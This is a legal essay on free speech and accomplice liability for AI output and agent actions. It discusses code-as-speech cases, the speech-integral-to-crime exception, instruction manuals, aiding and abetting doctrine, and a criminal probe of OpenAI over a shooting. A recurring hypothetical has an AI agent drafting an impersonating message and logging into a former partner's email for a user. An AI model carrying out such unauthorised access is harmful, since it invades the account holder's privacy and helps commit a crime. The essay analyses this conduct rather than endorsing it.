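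Judge Bright, who supplied the second vote for that majority, saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code is often not expressive, according to the case summary on Internet Library. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the case went back to the trial court. The withdrawn opinion isn't a precedent, though people still cite it for its reasoning.

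In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The government allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said he would need a licence to export an electronic version. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

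The next year another appeals court had to do that weighing. Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying, and a Norwegian teenager and two collaborators wrote a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program with an article about it. He said that a journalist has to show the evidence. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for getting around such protections.

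In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that programs can be speech, just as a recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven. But a recipe has no effect until somebody understands it, decides to cook and does the work, whereas a program can do its job after a single click. The court concluded that DeCSS had both expressive and functional parts, and that the law restricted it only because of what the program could do. It compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, some of which happen to have a slogan on them. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order barring Corley from posting the program.

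### Trading signals that left the user nothing to decide

A case about investment software extends the argument to words written in plain English and read by a human. From 1989, a company called AVCO sold a trading system, Recurrence, for $1,500 to $4,500. The computer versions took in live market prices and generated signals to buy or sell currency futures. AVCO told customers in its advertisements to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", and claimed in one that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704. The figures came from simulations, and customers who traded on the signals lost substantial amounts.

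The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, sued AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli. The fraud claims raised few constitutional problems, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. But the CFTC also alleged that AVCO had not registered as a trading adviser. Vartuli argued that the government cannot make people register before they publish.

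The Second Circuit rejected this defence in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). The court held that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not the kind of speech the First Amendment protects, because its signals were supposed to produce a trade "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The customer's role was to pass the instruction on, and the court saw no important difference between this and a system whose signals triggered trades electronically.

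The judges limited their decision, noting that diners give orders to waiters and doctors give instructions to patients, and that courts should not assume such words lack protection. Some customers had probably used Recurrence only as a source of information, and for them its output may well have been protected speech. The court therefore told the trial judge to narrow the order against AVCO to cover only automatic trading systems. One of the three judges agreed with the result on this point but did not join the reasoning.

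A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for publishers of books, newsletters, websites, manuals and software about futures trading who had challenged the same registration rule. According to FindLaw, the court found that the rule, as applied to them, regulated speech and not trading. The two decisions are compatible if the test is how the seller intends the product to be used. *Taucher* involved general advice that readers could weigh for themselves, while AVCO told its customers not to use their own judgment.

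*Vartuli* is also in tension with Judge Caproni's decision to treat RealPage's rent recommendations as commercial speech, although the Second Circuit's decisions bind her court. The Second Circuit doubted that Recurrence's output, to the extent it was speech, was commercial speech, because it guided people's investments and did more than propose a sale. Under *Vartuli*'s reasoning, a rent recommendation that a landlord considers would have more protection than Caproni gave it, and one that a landlord is meant to adopt automatically might have none.

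### Whether a tool call is a recipe or a lever

A recipe has no effect until a cook reads it, but an application acts on most tool calls directly, often without anyone reading the text. In *Vartuli* the court had to argue that a human trader could be as passive as an electronic circuit. A tool call needs no such argument, because an electronic circuit does carry it out. When the Second Circuit discussed *Vartuli* in *Corley*, it described what a programmer communicates to a computer as never protected. On that view, whether a model can be a speaker makes no difference to the call that logs in to the partner's account, since a human intruder who typed the same command would have no free speech defence either.

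The line should depend on whether a person has to understand the text and make a decision before anything happens, rather than on what the text looks like. This test fits both *Corley* and *Vartuli*. *Corley* contrasted programs with recipes on the assumption that ordinary English has no effect until a person understands it and acts, but agents have made that assumption unreliable. Suppose one model writes a plan in English for getting into the partner's account and passes it to an agent with a web browser, which carries it out. The plan is written like a recipe, but it takes effect without a person acting on it, as a program does. Conversely, a developer may study a tool call in a manual to learn how such calls work.

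This test is easy to apply to the log-in, but other cases are harder. Suppose Dana asks for a script that guesses passwords, and the assistant displays it without running it. A security student could learn from the same script, so *Junger* and *Corley* suggest that it has some protection, assuming that AI output can have any. But Corley lost his case over posting a program, and the court did not need to find that he had used it to decrypt any films. A legislature can therefore restrict the distribution of code because of what the code does, even before anyone runs it, if the law passes intermediate scrutiny.

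The court in *Corley* reasoned partly that a program on a public website can spread around the world almost instantly. A script in a private chat doesn't spread like that, though a chatbot could write a similar one for anybody who asked. The product also matters, because in an ordinary chat window Dana would have to copy the script, save it and work out how to run it, while in a coding agent a single click might be enough.

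Clicks also complicate the case where an assistant drafts a message and then sends it. While the draft is on the screen, Dana can read, change or delete it, so it resembles a recipe. If the agent asks for approval before sending the message, the case moves back towards preparation, but perhaps not very far. The court in *Corley* did not think that a "momentary intercession of human action" turned a program into something like a blueprint. An approval screen matters most when the user reads what is on it. If a company advertises that its agent can be left to run by itself, and its users approve everything without looking, the arrangement begins to resemble Recurrence.

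Words do not lose protection because an agent sends them through a tool call, however. The call produces a message for a person to read, much as a printing press produces pamphlets, which the First Amendment protects. In the lawful version of Dana's case, the agent sends the email provider an honest recovery request in Dana's name. A law that punished this request for its content would restrict Dana's speech, even though Dana neither typed it nor pressed "send". A message in which Dana poses as someone else to get into the account is a form of deception, and having software send it gives it no more protection.

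A post that an agent publishes raises the same problem with a larger audience. If a user tells an agent to post a defence of the town's new bus lanes, the user has chosen the message and left the wording to the model, much as a politician does with a speechwriter. It would be odd to say that nobody is speaking. If the user instead tells the agent to post whatever will attract the most attention, and never looks at the results, it is hard to find a human choice behind any particular post, and Barrett's question becomes a serious one. Even then, readers may have a right to receive the posts.

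Even a call that only fetches information can involve the First Amendment. A web search is as mechanical as a payment, and the model's search terms are instructions to a machine. But a state that prohibited assistants from retrieving pages about abortion or gun laws would be keeping those pages from people who had asked to read them.

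## When words are part of a crime

Even if courts decide that a model's answers are speech, the First Amendment will not protect all of them. People commit many ordinary crimes by speaking or writing. A blackmailer sends a letter, and two companies fix prices by agreeing on them. The state may punish some of this speech under an exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, which comes from a dispute over who could buy ice in Kansas City. The exception covers speech that helps cause or threatens some other illegal act.

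### The union and the ice company

In the 1940s about 200 peddlers sold ice from door to door in Kansas City, and about 160 of them belonged to a union. When most of the others refused to join, the union asked the city's wholesalers to stop selling them ice. Every wholesaler agreed except the Empire Storage and Ice Company. As Justice Black recounts in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), union members then picketed Empire peacefully, with placards truthfully complaining that it sold ice to non-union peddlers. Most of the truck drivers working for Empire's customers were union members too and refused to cross the picket line, so Empire lost 85% of its business.

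Empire could not legally accept the union's demand, because the agreement would have restrained trade, a crime in Missouri with a maximum sentence of five years. Empire asked a court to stop the picketing, and the union claimed a right to free speech. The Supreme Court sided with Empire, holding that free speech does not extend to words used as "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute". The immediate purpose of this picketing was to make Empire join an illegal agreement. Black reasoned that if the Constitution protected words used in that way, states could hardly enforce their laws against price-fixing and conspiracy, because people make agreements by talking and writing.

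The placards were true, and the union could presumably have printed the same complaint in an article calling for a change in Missouri's law. The words lost protection because of what the union used them to do. Accurate information can therefore be part of a crime, and someone who reads only the text may not be able to tell when it is.

### A separate illegal act

The Supreme Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005, but then cited it six times in about a decade, according to law professor Eugene Volokh in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*. Volokh is "not a fan" of the exception, and he objects when governments treat speech as integral to illegal conduct merely because the challenged law bans it. A federal trial court made the same objection in *United States v. Matusiewicz* (2015), writing in a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy that,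 on that view, "the speech would automatically be integral to committing the offense".

Volokh argues that the speech must help cause, or threaten, some illegal act *other than* the speech itself. A state cannot satisfy this by labelling the speech "sedition" or "breach of the peace". He complained that lower courts had ignored the limit when they upheld laws on what psychotherapists may say to their clients. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court took much the same view when it required a "close causal connection" to something separately unlawful.

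Volokh writes that even a real connection between speech and another crime only "opens the door to possible restrictions". Courts must then define each restriction narrowly enough to protect people who would use the speech lawfully. He therefore treats *Giboney* less as a single exception than as a guide to creating others, such as those for incitement and solicitation. These exceptions have different limits because the words contribute to crime in different ways.

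### Incitement, solicitation and encouragement

Incitement means urging other people to break the law. Ohio convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for a speech at a rally. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a state may not punish someone for advocating crime in the abstract. It may punish advocacy only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The imminence requirement makes sense for a speech that might stir up a crowd, because people have time to cool down or hear the other side if the danger is further off.

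Solicitation, which means asking or proposing that someone commit a crime, has no such requirement. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a case about a federal law against offering or requesting child sexual abuse images, the Supreme Court held that offers to engage in illegal transactions have no First Amendment protection. It distinguished proposing something illegal from abstract advocacy. Someone who asks a friend to commit a murder next month therefore cannot rely on *Brandenburg*. In a draft brief, Volokh traces the power to punish solicitation to *Giboney*. He explains the difference by arguing that a public speech in favour of violence usually contains some criticism of society, which most listeners can take in without hurting anyone. A private proposal to a person chosen for their willingness to commit the crime has little of that value.

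The line between the two can be thin, however. Ronald Krotoszynski, in an essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), discusses Henry II, the English king whose angry words about Archbishop Thomas Becket led four knights to kill him. A prosecutor might struggle to prove incitement but do much better charging the king with solicitation or conspiracy over the same words. Krotoszynski thinks this makes no sense, because the protection of speech should not depend on which charge a prosecutor picks. His criticism is fair, and it is a reason to look at the facts the different tests have in common.

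In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a law against encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to enter or remain in the country illegally. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), Helaman Hansen made nearly $2 million by falsely telling hundreds of noncitizens that they could become citizens through adult adoption. Read literally, the law might also have covered a woman who tells her undocumented brother that he ought to stay. The Court avoided this by giving "encourage or induce" its narrow criminal-law meaning, so that the statute covers only the purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts that the defendant knows to be illegal.

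Overstaying a visa is often a civil violation, not a crime. Volokh recalls on The Volokh Conspiracy that he argued in an earlier immigration case that the government should not be able to criminalize soliciting an act that is not itself a crime. Justice Gorsuch similarly observed at the oral argument that the law normally does not punish speech more severely than the conduct it concerns. If this is right, whether an assistant's words are integral to a crime may depend on the state where the user lives.

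Brandenburg's speech and Hansen's promises were attempts to influence other people's decisions. A person who asks an assistant how to get into someone's email account has usually already decided to do it and wants instructions. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided how far the First Amendment protects instructions, as Justice Stevens pointed out in 2002, so most of the law on them comes from lower courts.

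### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old disabled son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him to get $2 million that Trevor had received in a legal settlement. Perry had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers. The victims' families sued the manual's publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

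Paladin wanted a court to rule that the First Amendment barred the claim whatever the facts were, so it stipulated (formally agreed, for the purposes of its motion) to almost everything the families alleged. According to Judge Luttig's opinion in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), Paladin accepted that it had "intended to attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals", that it had intended and known that they would use the book to plan and commit murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that the trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and ruled for Paladin because the book "merely advocates or teaches murder".

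The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. Judge Luttig reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for lawbreaking, but the families claimed that Paladin had helped a murderer by giving him detailed instructions, so imminence was irrelevant. He wrote that the instructions were so thorough that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013).

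Paladin made the case much easier by stipulating that it wanted criminals to use the book. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that readers could misuse information, since otherwise anyone who published for a large audience would be at risk. Because of the stipulation, the court did not have to decide exactly when. Luttig also relied on intent to reassure film-makers and broadcasters, who feared being sued whenever a viewer copied a crime. They do not normally intend to help the imitator, and their work would rarely give a jury grounds to infer that they did.

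In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh says the court in the *Hit Man* case was wrong to find virtually no lawful value in the book, because he thinks most of its readers were probably curious or looking for vicarious thrills. He also doubts that intent is a good basis for restricting a publication, since juries have to guess at it and publishers with different motives can distribute the same text. For example, after the lawsuit took the book off the market, opponents of censorship posted copies online. A law that required an intent to help criminals would not apply to them, although their copies were just as useful to a murderer.

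Volokh also objects to the court's main legal argument. Luttig reasoned that laws on aiding and abetting apply to everyone, so applying them to speech raises little difficulty. Volokh replies that courts had developed those laws for people who knew they were helping a particular criminal. Using them against someone who sells information to unknown customers would be "a significant extension of the law, not just an application". The Supreme Court's later decision in *Holder* strengthens this objection because it treated a general ban as a restriction on speech.

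Most courts have refused to impose liability in less extreme cases, as Henderson and colleagues note. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a California court rejected a claim against a television network over a crime that the attackers had allegedly copied from a film. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to readers who relied on it and became seriously ill. These decisions are easy to reconcile with *Rice* because neither company wanted to cause harm. *McCoy v. Stewart* (2002) is harder to reconcile. A former gang leader had advised gang members on how to enforce discipline, and the Ninth Circuit applied *Brandenburg* and held that the First Amendment protected him. Advising a particular group whose habits he knew looks closer to taking part in a crime than publishing a book does.

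### Intent, knowledge and explosives

In 1999 Congress dealt with instructions about explosives in a statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p). It does not make teaching people about explosives a crime in general, which would cover chemistry lecturers and mining engineers. The teacher must have one of two mental states:

- The teacher intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The teacher gives the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

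The statute therefore requires more for an offence when someone publishes to the world than when they speak to one person. It is an offence to explain the information to a man who has just announced an attack, but not to post it on a website while only suspecting that some visitor will misuse it. Volokh reports that one website operator pleaded guilty in 2002 to distributing such information with criminal intent.

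Volokh would treat knowledge as enough whenever someone speaks to a known criminal, whatever the subject. He imagines a retired burglar whose friend wants advice for a break-in. The burglar says the job is too dangerous, asks for no share of the proceeds, and explains what the friend needs to know. The burglar doesn't want the crime to happen, but he has helped just as much as if he did. The example is useful for thinking about AI because it doesn't depend on the helper wanting anything, and an assistant could give the same warning followed by the same help.

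### The seminar and the tax return

*United States v. Freeman* (1985) is especially helpful because one man gave similar advice in two settings. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. John Freeman ran seminars for people who objected to income tax and taught them to fill in their returns so that they showed no taxable income. A jury convicted him on fourteen counts of helping people to file false returns, after the trial judge told the jurors that free speech was not an issue.

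The Ninth Circuit reversed on twelve of the counts. Some evidence, which Kennedy called weak, suggested that Freeman had criticised the tax laws in general terms without urging anyone to break them immediately. He had also told some audiences to check his advice because he wasn't a lawyer. The jury should therefore have had the chance to consider whether his words met the *Brandenburg* test.

The other two counts involved Lonnie Prather, who brought his own tax returns to Freeman. Freeman prepared a draft for him, then reviewed and approved the forms after Prather had filled them in. The court saw no possible First Amendment defence on these counts, even if Freeman had only talked, because his intent and the meaning of his words were "so close in time and purpose to a substantive evil" that they had become part of the crime.

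Freeman's scheme and political motive stayed the same throughout, but the law treated him differently when he went from lecturing an audience to working on one person's tax return. That is roughly the difference between explaining a subject and tailoring or preparing something for a user.

There has been some confusion about how soon a crime must follow the advice. In *United States v. Dahlstrom* (1983), the Ninth Circuit overturned the convictions of people who promoted a tax shelter. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to decide whether advisers could escape prosecution merely because their clients did not file the returns immediately, but the Court declined to hear the case. Kennedy later distinguished *Dahlstrom*, reasoning that the legality of the shelter was unsettled, so the prosecution had not shown that an imminent violation was likely.

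Volokh argues that requiring imminence makes little sense for instructions, because people who want instructions tend to plan ahead. Detailed help with a bombing is at least as dangerous months beforehand as it is the day before. How close advice is to the crime still matters, but the number of steps and decisions left is probably a better measure of that than the number of days. When Freeman approved Prather's forms, Prather had almost nothing left to do except file them.

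### What moves instructions towards crime

Volokh proposes that speech which substantially helps crime should lose protection in three situations:

1. The speaker says it to a few people, knowing that they are likely to use it to commit a crime or escape punishment.
2. It has virtually no lawful uses, even when published widely. His examples are computer passwords and social security numbers.
3. It could contribute to extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

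He is confident about speech to known criminals but tentative about the other two categories, because courts might gradually stretch them to cover valuable speech. His proposal is not law, but together with *Rice*, *Freeman* and the explosives statute, it suggests that four factors affect whether instructions are criminal: how specific they are, whether the speaker knows who will use them and for what, how close they are to the crime, and whether they have any other use. The seriousness of the harm can also justify more caution, even when the other factors are unclear.

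Specificity is easy to confuse with technical detail. A lecture on how email providers protect accounts may be highly technical without describing any particular account. The partner's password might be only eight characters long, but Dana could use it for almost nothing except logging in to the partner's account. Volokh adds that restricting facts about particular people or computers may work because few people know them. General knowledge, by contrast, is usually available elsewhere.

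If Dana asks only how account recovery works, the explanation should be protected, assuming that an assistant's answers are speech. It is general, it leaves Dana with many decisions to make, and most people who ask have lost their own passwords. The result is less certain if Dana first announces a plan to read the partner's email in secret. The assistant, like the retired burglar, would then be talking to someone with a known criminal purpose. Even so, Volokh's test applies only to speech that *substantially* helps a crime. An explanation of what computer-crime law forbids would hardly do that, and it might persuade Dana to drop the plan.

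A tailored plan is riskier because the assistant usually learns from the request what the plan is for. To plan how to enter this partner's account, the assistant has to know whose account it is. Dana may have an innocent explanation, such as a partner in hospital who has asked for help. Without such an explanation, the plan has few uses other than the offence, and the assistant's position resembles Freeman's when he worked on Prather's return.

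A prepared item leaves its user with almost no decisions to make. For example, a draft in which Dana poses as someone else is ready to send. The draft could have a lawful use, perhaps in a security exercise for the firm's employees, but that is unlikely if the request names the former partner. *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), which Luttig cites, is a useful comparison. The defendants distributed a computer program that helped people record and analyse illegal bets. The Ninth Circuit found the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to have First Amendment protection.

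Of the four facts, specificity and closeness to the act generally increase as the assistant moves from explaining to preparing, but knowledge of a criminal plan can be present from Dana's first sentence. A refusal rule that considered only the type of help would miss that knowledge.

It is also hard to decide whether a chatbot is more like an author or an adviser. An author cannot choose among readers, which is why courts hesitate to hold publishers responsible for what the worst readers do. An adviser talks to one person and can take account of what that person says. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, but the company's decision about how the model should respond affects everyone who asks something similar. If the request reveals nothing about the user's purpose, the company is in much the same position as a publisher and should consider the whole range of likely users. But once Dana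 has described the plan, the fact that thousands of other users are honest is no reason to help with it.

### Why execution needs no exception

*Giboney* and the cases that followed it explain when a state may punish words because of their connection with an illegal act. Logging in to the partner's account conveys no message and is itself the illegal act, so the state needs no exception to free-speech protection to punish it. Volokh similarly says that if courts treat a restriction on computer code as aimed at what the code does when a machine runs it, his test would cover only human-language descriptions of the code.

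Some acts of execution consist of words. Before it logs in, Dana's agent might send the email provider a message in which Dana poses as someone else. A person may read the message and act on it, so the state still needs a reason why it can be punished as speech. It has one, because the law has long punished fraud, and courts also apply *Giboney* to it. In *United States v. Meredith* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld convictions for conspiracy and fraud because the defendants' speech was integral to the crime, according to Willamette Law Online. The agent's message would be a step in the offence, whereas a draft on Dana's screen only makes that step easier.

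In the lawful version of the case, Dana does not need the First Amendment to defend the log-in either, because it is not an offence. An assistant deciding whether to explain something may have to weigh the explanation's value to other people, but the decision to log in depends mainly on whether this user is allowed to open this account.

### A 2023 view of chatbots

In 2023, when the typical chatbot could only answer questions, Henderson and colleagues considered how these doctrines would apply to AI companies. They imagined a user who asks a model for a manual on becoming a hitman, follows it and kills someone. A human author of such a manual might be liable under *Rice*, but the company that made the model probably would not be. They expected the law to exclude liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases", based on *Rice* and on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court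 rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack. Carelessness would not be enough to make the company liable, and a general awareness that the model sometimes gives dangerous advice probably would not be either.

Henderson and colleagues described two situations in which liability was more plausible. In one, a company tells the people who rate its model's answers to always reward helpfulness, with no exception for criminal requests. In the other, somebody deliberately retrains a model for a harmful purpose. Both depend on what people did during training, because Henderson and colleagues thought it pointless to look for intent in the model.

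They also worried that if liability depends on what a company knows, the company may prefer not to find out what its model produces. For defamation, they proposed replacing the test of the company's state of mind with an objective standard, under which a company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce the risk of false statements. They did not work out an equivalent rule for help with crime, though they suggested that liability law might need rethinking more generally.

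Their conclusion still seems sensible as a prediction about answers. An AI company rarely wants its users to commit crimes, and few would make Paladin's stipulation. The argument is weaker for agents. A company that knows only that a small share of its model's answers are dangerous does not know of any particular crime. But an agent may work on one task for an hour, and its records could show the partner's name, Dana's plan and the lack of any authority to open the account. Henderson and colleagues accepted that a company might meet the knowledge requirement if it deliberately ignored specific incidents connected with a crime. If a monitoring system flagged Dana's session before the log-in and the company had chosen never to look at such warnings, the company would be closer to that situation than a chatbot company usually was in 2023.

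Their closest example to an agent is a chatbot that a third party connects directly to social media to harass vulnerable people. They thought the third party's intervention might reduce the chance of liability for the AI system. A company that sells an agent with its own email and browser tools would find that argument harder to make, because it supplied the connection itself. Dana would still have chosen the target, and a prosecutor would still have to prove someone intended the unauthorised access.

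## Aiding and abetting: when help makes the helper responsible

Even when the First Amendment does not protect speech, a prosecutor or an injured person still has to prove a crime or a tort. When someone else did the harm, the usual claim is that the speaker aided and abetted it. Aiding and abetting also covers help that involves no speech, such as lending a burglar a ladder, so it can apply to everything an AI agent does for Dana, from the first explanation to the log-in.

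### The three elements

Details vary between criminal and civil cases and from state to state, but a claim of aiding and abetting usually has three elements:

1. Someone other than the helper commits a wrong.
2. The helper assists it. In civil cases the assistance must be substantial.
3. The helper has a guilty state of mind, which the Supreme Court describes as taking part in the wrong in order to make it succeed.

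If Dana reads about account recovery, then abandons the plan without acting on it, no one has aided a wrong, because Dana has not committed one. The first element is also missing in the lawful version of the example. Dana commits no wrong by opening the firm's own account, so even an agent that does all the work has not aided a wrong.

*Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the leading civil case, shows that helpers can be liable for a harm they did not know would happen. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed a doctor named Michael Halberstam during a break-in in Washington. Linda Hamilton lived with Welch and did his paperwork, including typing letters to buyers and keeping records of what he sold. She was not at the break-in and did not know he would kill anyone. A federal appeals court held her liable for the death because she knew she was helping with some kind of theft, and violence is a foreseeable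 risk of burglary. The court weighed six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long she helped. People now give AI agents the same sort of paperwork that Hamilton did.

### Sugar and morphine

Hamilton knew Welch well, but most companies know only that some of their customers are probably breaking the law. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of five men who sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up at illegal stills near Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged them with joining the distillers' conspiracy. At least one of them seems to have known what a customer was doing, because he refused the man credit, saying "your business is too risky". The Court held that a seller who knows that a buyer will distil illegally, but does not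 know about a conspiracy, is not a member of it. Since the prosecutors had not charged the suppliers with aiding the distilling itself, the Court did not decide whether they could have.

Three years later, the drug wholesaler Direct Sales argued that *Falcone* protected anyone who makes a lawful sale to a known criminal. It had sold morphine by post to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but by late 1939 Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or roughly 300 times as much morphine. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The company still offered bulk discounts, and once sent Tate a red sticker suggesting that he stock up.

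In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. The Court distinguished knowledge from intent, but said a jury could infer intent from knowledge here because the company had encouraged its buyer, Tate, to purchase morphine and had profited from the sales. The type of product also mattered. Large orders and aggressive selling prove little about a sugar merchant, but they can show that a morphine seller knows what the buyer is doing, because morphine outside medical channels goes mostly to addicts. The Court added that a casual sale would not always support a conspiracy charge, even if the goods were restricted and the seller knew the buyer's purpose was illegal.

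A general explanation of how account recovery works is like sugar, because people want it for many reasons. A message in which Dana poses as the former partner is closer to morphine, because the request suggests what the message is for. The comparison is imperfect because no law requires a licence to write a deceptive email, and because Tate's orders revealed his business only as they accumulated over years. An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations may never detect such a pattern, although the company's records might contain one.

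### Taamneh and the value of knowing more

The modern rule comes from a terrorism case, which Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarizes. A member of ISIS killed a man named Alassaf at a nightclub in Turkey. His family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism recover damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance. ISIS supporters had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family argued that the companies knew this and did too little to remove them.

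The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) reports that the Court read "knowing" and "substantial" together, so that less of one requires more of the other. Someone who hears the plan for a bank robbery and then drives the robbers to the bank has done enough to be liable, even if the drive takes five minutes. A company that knows only that there are terrorists among its billion users would have to help them much more to be liable. The defendant must also have assisted a particular wrong. *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, quotes the Court as saying that assistance to a "transcendent 'enterprise'" is not enough. The family had to connect the companies to the nightclub attack, and they had no evidence that the companies had treated ISIS differently from anyone else.

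The platforms' algorithms had allegedly recommended ISIS videos to users. The Court treated the algorithms as part of the general service because they matched all kinds of content with whoever was likely to watch it. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but, according to the law firm Akerman, wrote separately that the decisions that day were narrow.

### Gun makers and internet providers

Two years later, Mexico argued that seven American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. Justice Kagan's opinion for a unanimous Court accepted that such sales take place and that the manufacturers know it (quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). But Mexico had not identified any particular sale that a particular manufacturer had helped with. Kagan wrote that someone can aid a whole category of crimes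 only through help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The manufacturers sold to dealers through independent distributors and treated honest and dishonest dealers alike.

Kagan also distinguished doing something from failing to do something. Mexico complained that the manufacturers had failed to supervise dealers or develop serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Omissions like these rarely amount to aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. On this reasoning, an AI company does not aid a crime merely by shipping a model without a better safety filter, though it may still have been negligent. Mexico relied on aiding and abetting because a federal statute protects gun makers from ordinary negligence claims over the misuse of their products. AI companies have no equivalent protection, so a person harmed through a chatbot can argue that the company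 was negligent or that the product was defective, as Megan Garcia did, without proving that anyone wanted the harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court was even more protective of suppliers in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices that linked particular connections to illegal copying. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. According to Sony, Cox permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

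All nine justices thought Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is responsible for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, for example by advertising its software as a way to get free music, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve customers the provider knows are infringing is not enough.

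Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. She thought the majority had no good reason to rule out ordinary aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. A person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, may be liable even without wanting anyone to get hurt. In her view, Cox was not liable because the notices identified only connections, so Cox could not tell which member of a household had copied the music, or whether a neighbour had used the Wi-Fi. She also pointed out that, under the majority's rule, a provider can sell a connection without any risk of liability to a customer who says he needs it because another provider cut him off after years of piracy.

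*Cox* is a copyright case, so it applies to other kinds of help only by analogy. The majority was reluctant to extend a form of liability that courts had read into the Copyright Act, which does not mention it. By contrast, Congress has expressly made it a federal crime to aid another federal crime, and tort law has long recognised aiding and abetting. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies over copyright infringement by their users.

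If courts did borrow from *Cox*, the difference between the two opinions would matter in Dana's case. An assistant with millions of lawful uses is not tailored to breaking into email, and its maker does not advertise it for that. Under the majority's test, the company would not be liable even if Dana announced the plan in the first message. In Sotomayor's opinion, Cox was not liable because it lacked that kind of knowledge, so her approach would give Dana's announcement much more weight.

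### The shooting at Florida State University

Florida may provide the first serious test of these principles for AI advice. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with murder. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) lists questions that, according to the authorities, he put to ChatGPT shortly before the attack. He asked when the last school shooting had been, how many victims it takes to get media coverage, and "What about 3 plus at FSU?" He also asked when the student union would be busiest, and his last question was about the safety on his shotgun.

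In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports his claim that if a human had been answering Ikner, prosecutors "would be charging them with murder". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual, publicly available answers and had not encouraged anything illegal.

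The claim that the answers were factual does not help OpenAI much, because accuracy makes information more useful to a criminal, as with the correct combination to a safe. Nor is the lack of encouragement decisive, because a person can aid a crime without encouraging it. OpenAI's point about public sources is better, since it suggests that ChatGPT's contribution was small and makes the company look like a merchant selling ordinary goods. But it isn't a complete defense either, since a getaway driver is still an accomplice even if the robbers could have escaped without him.

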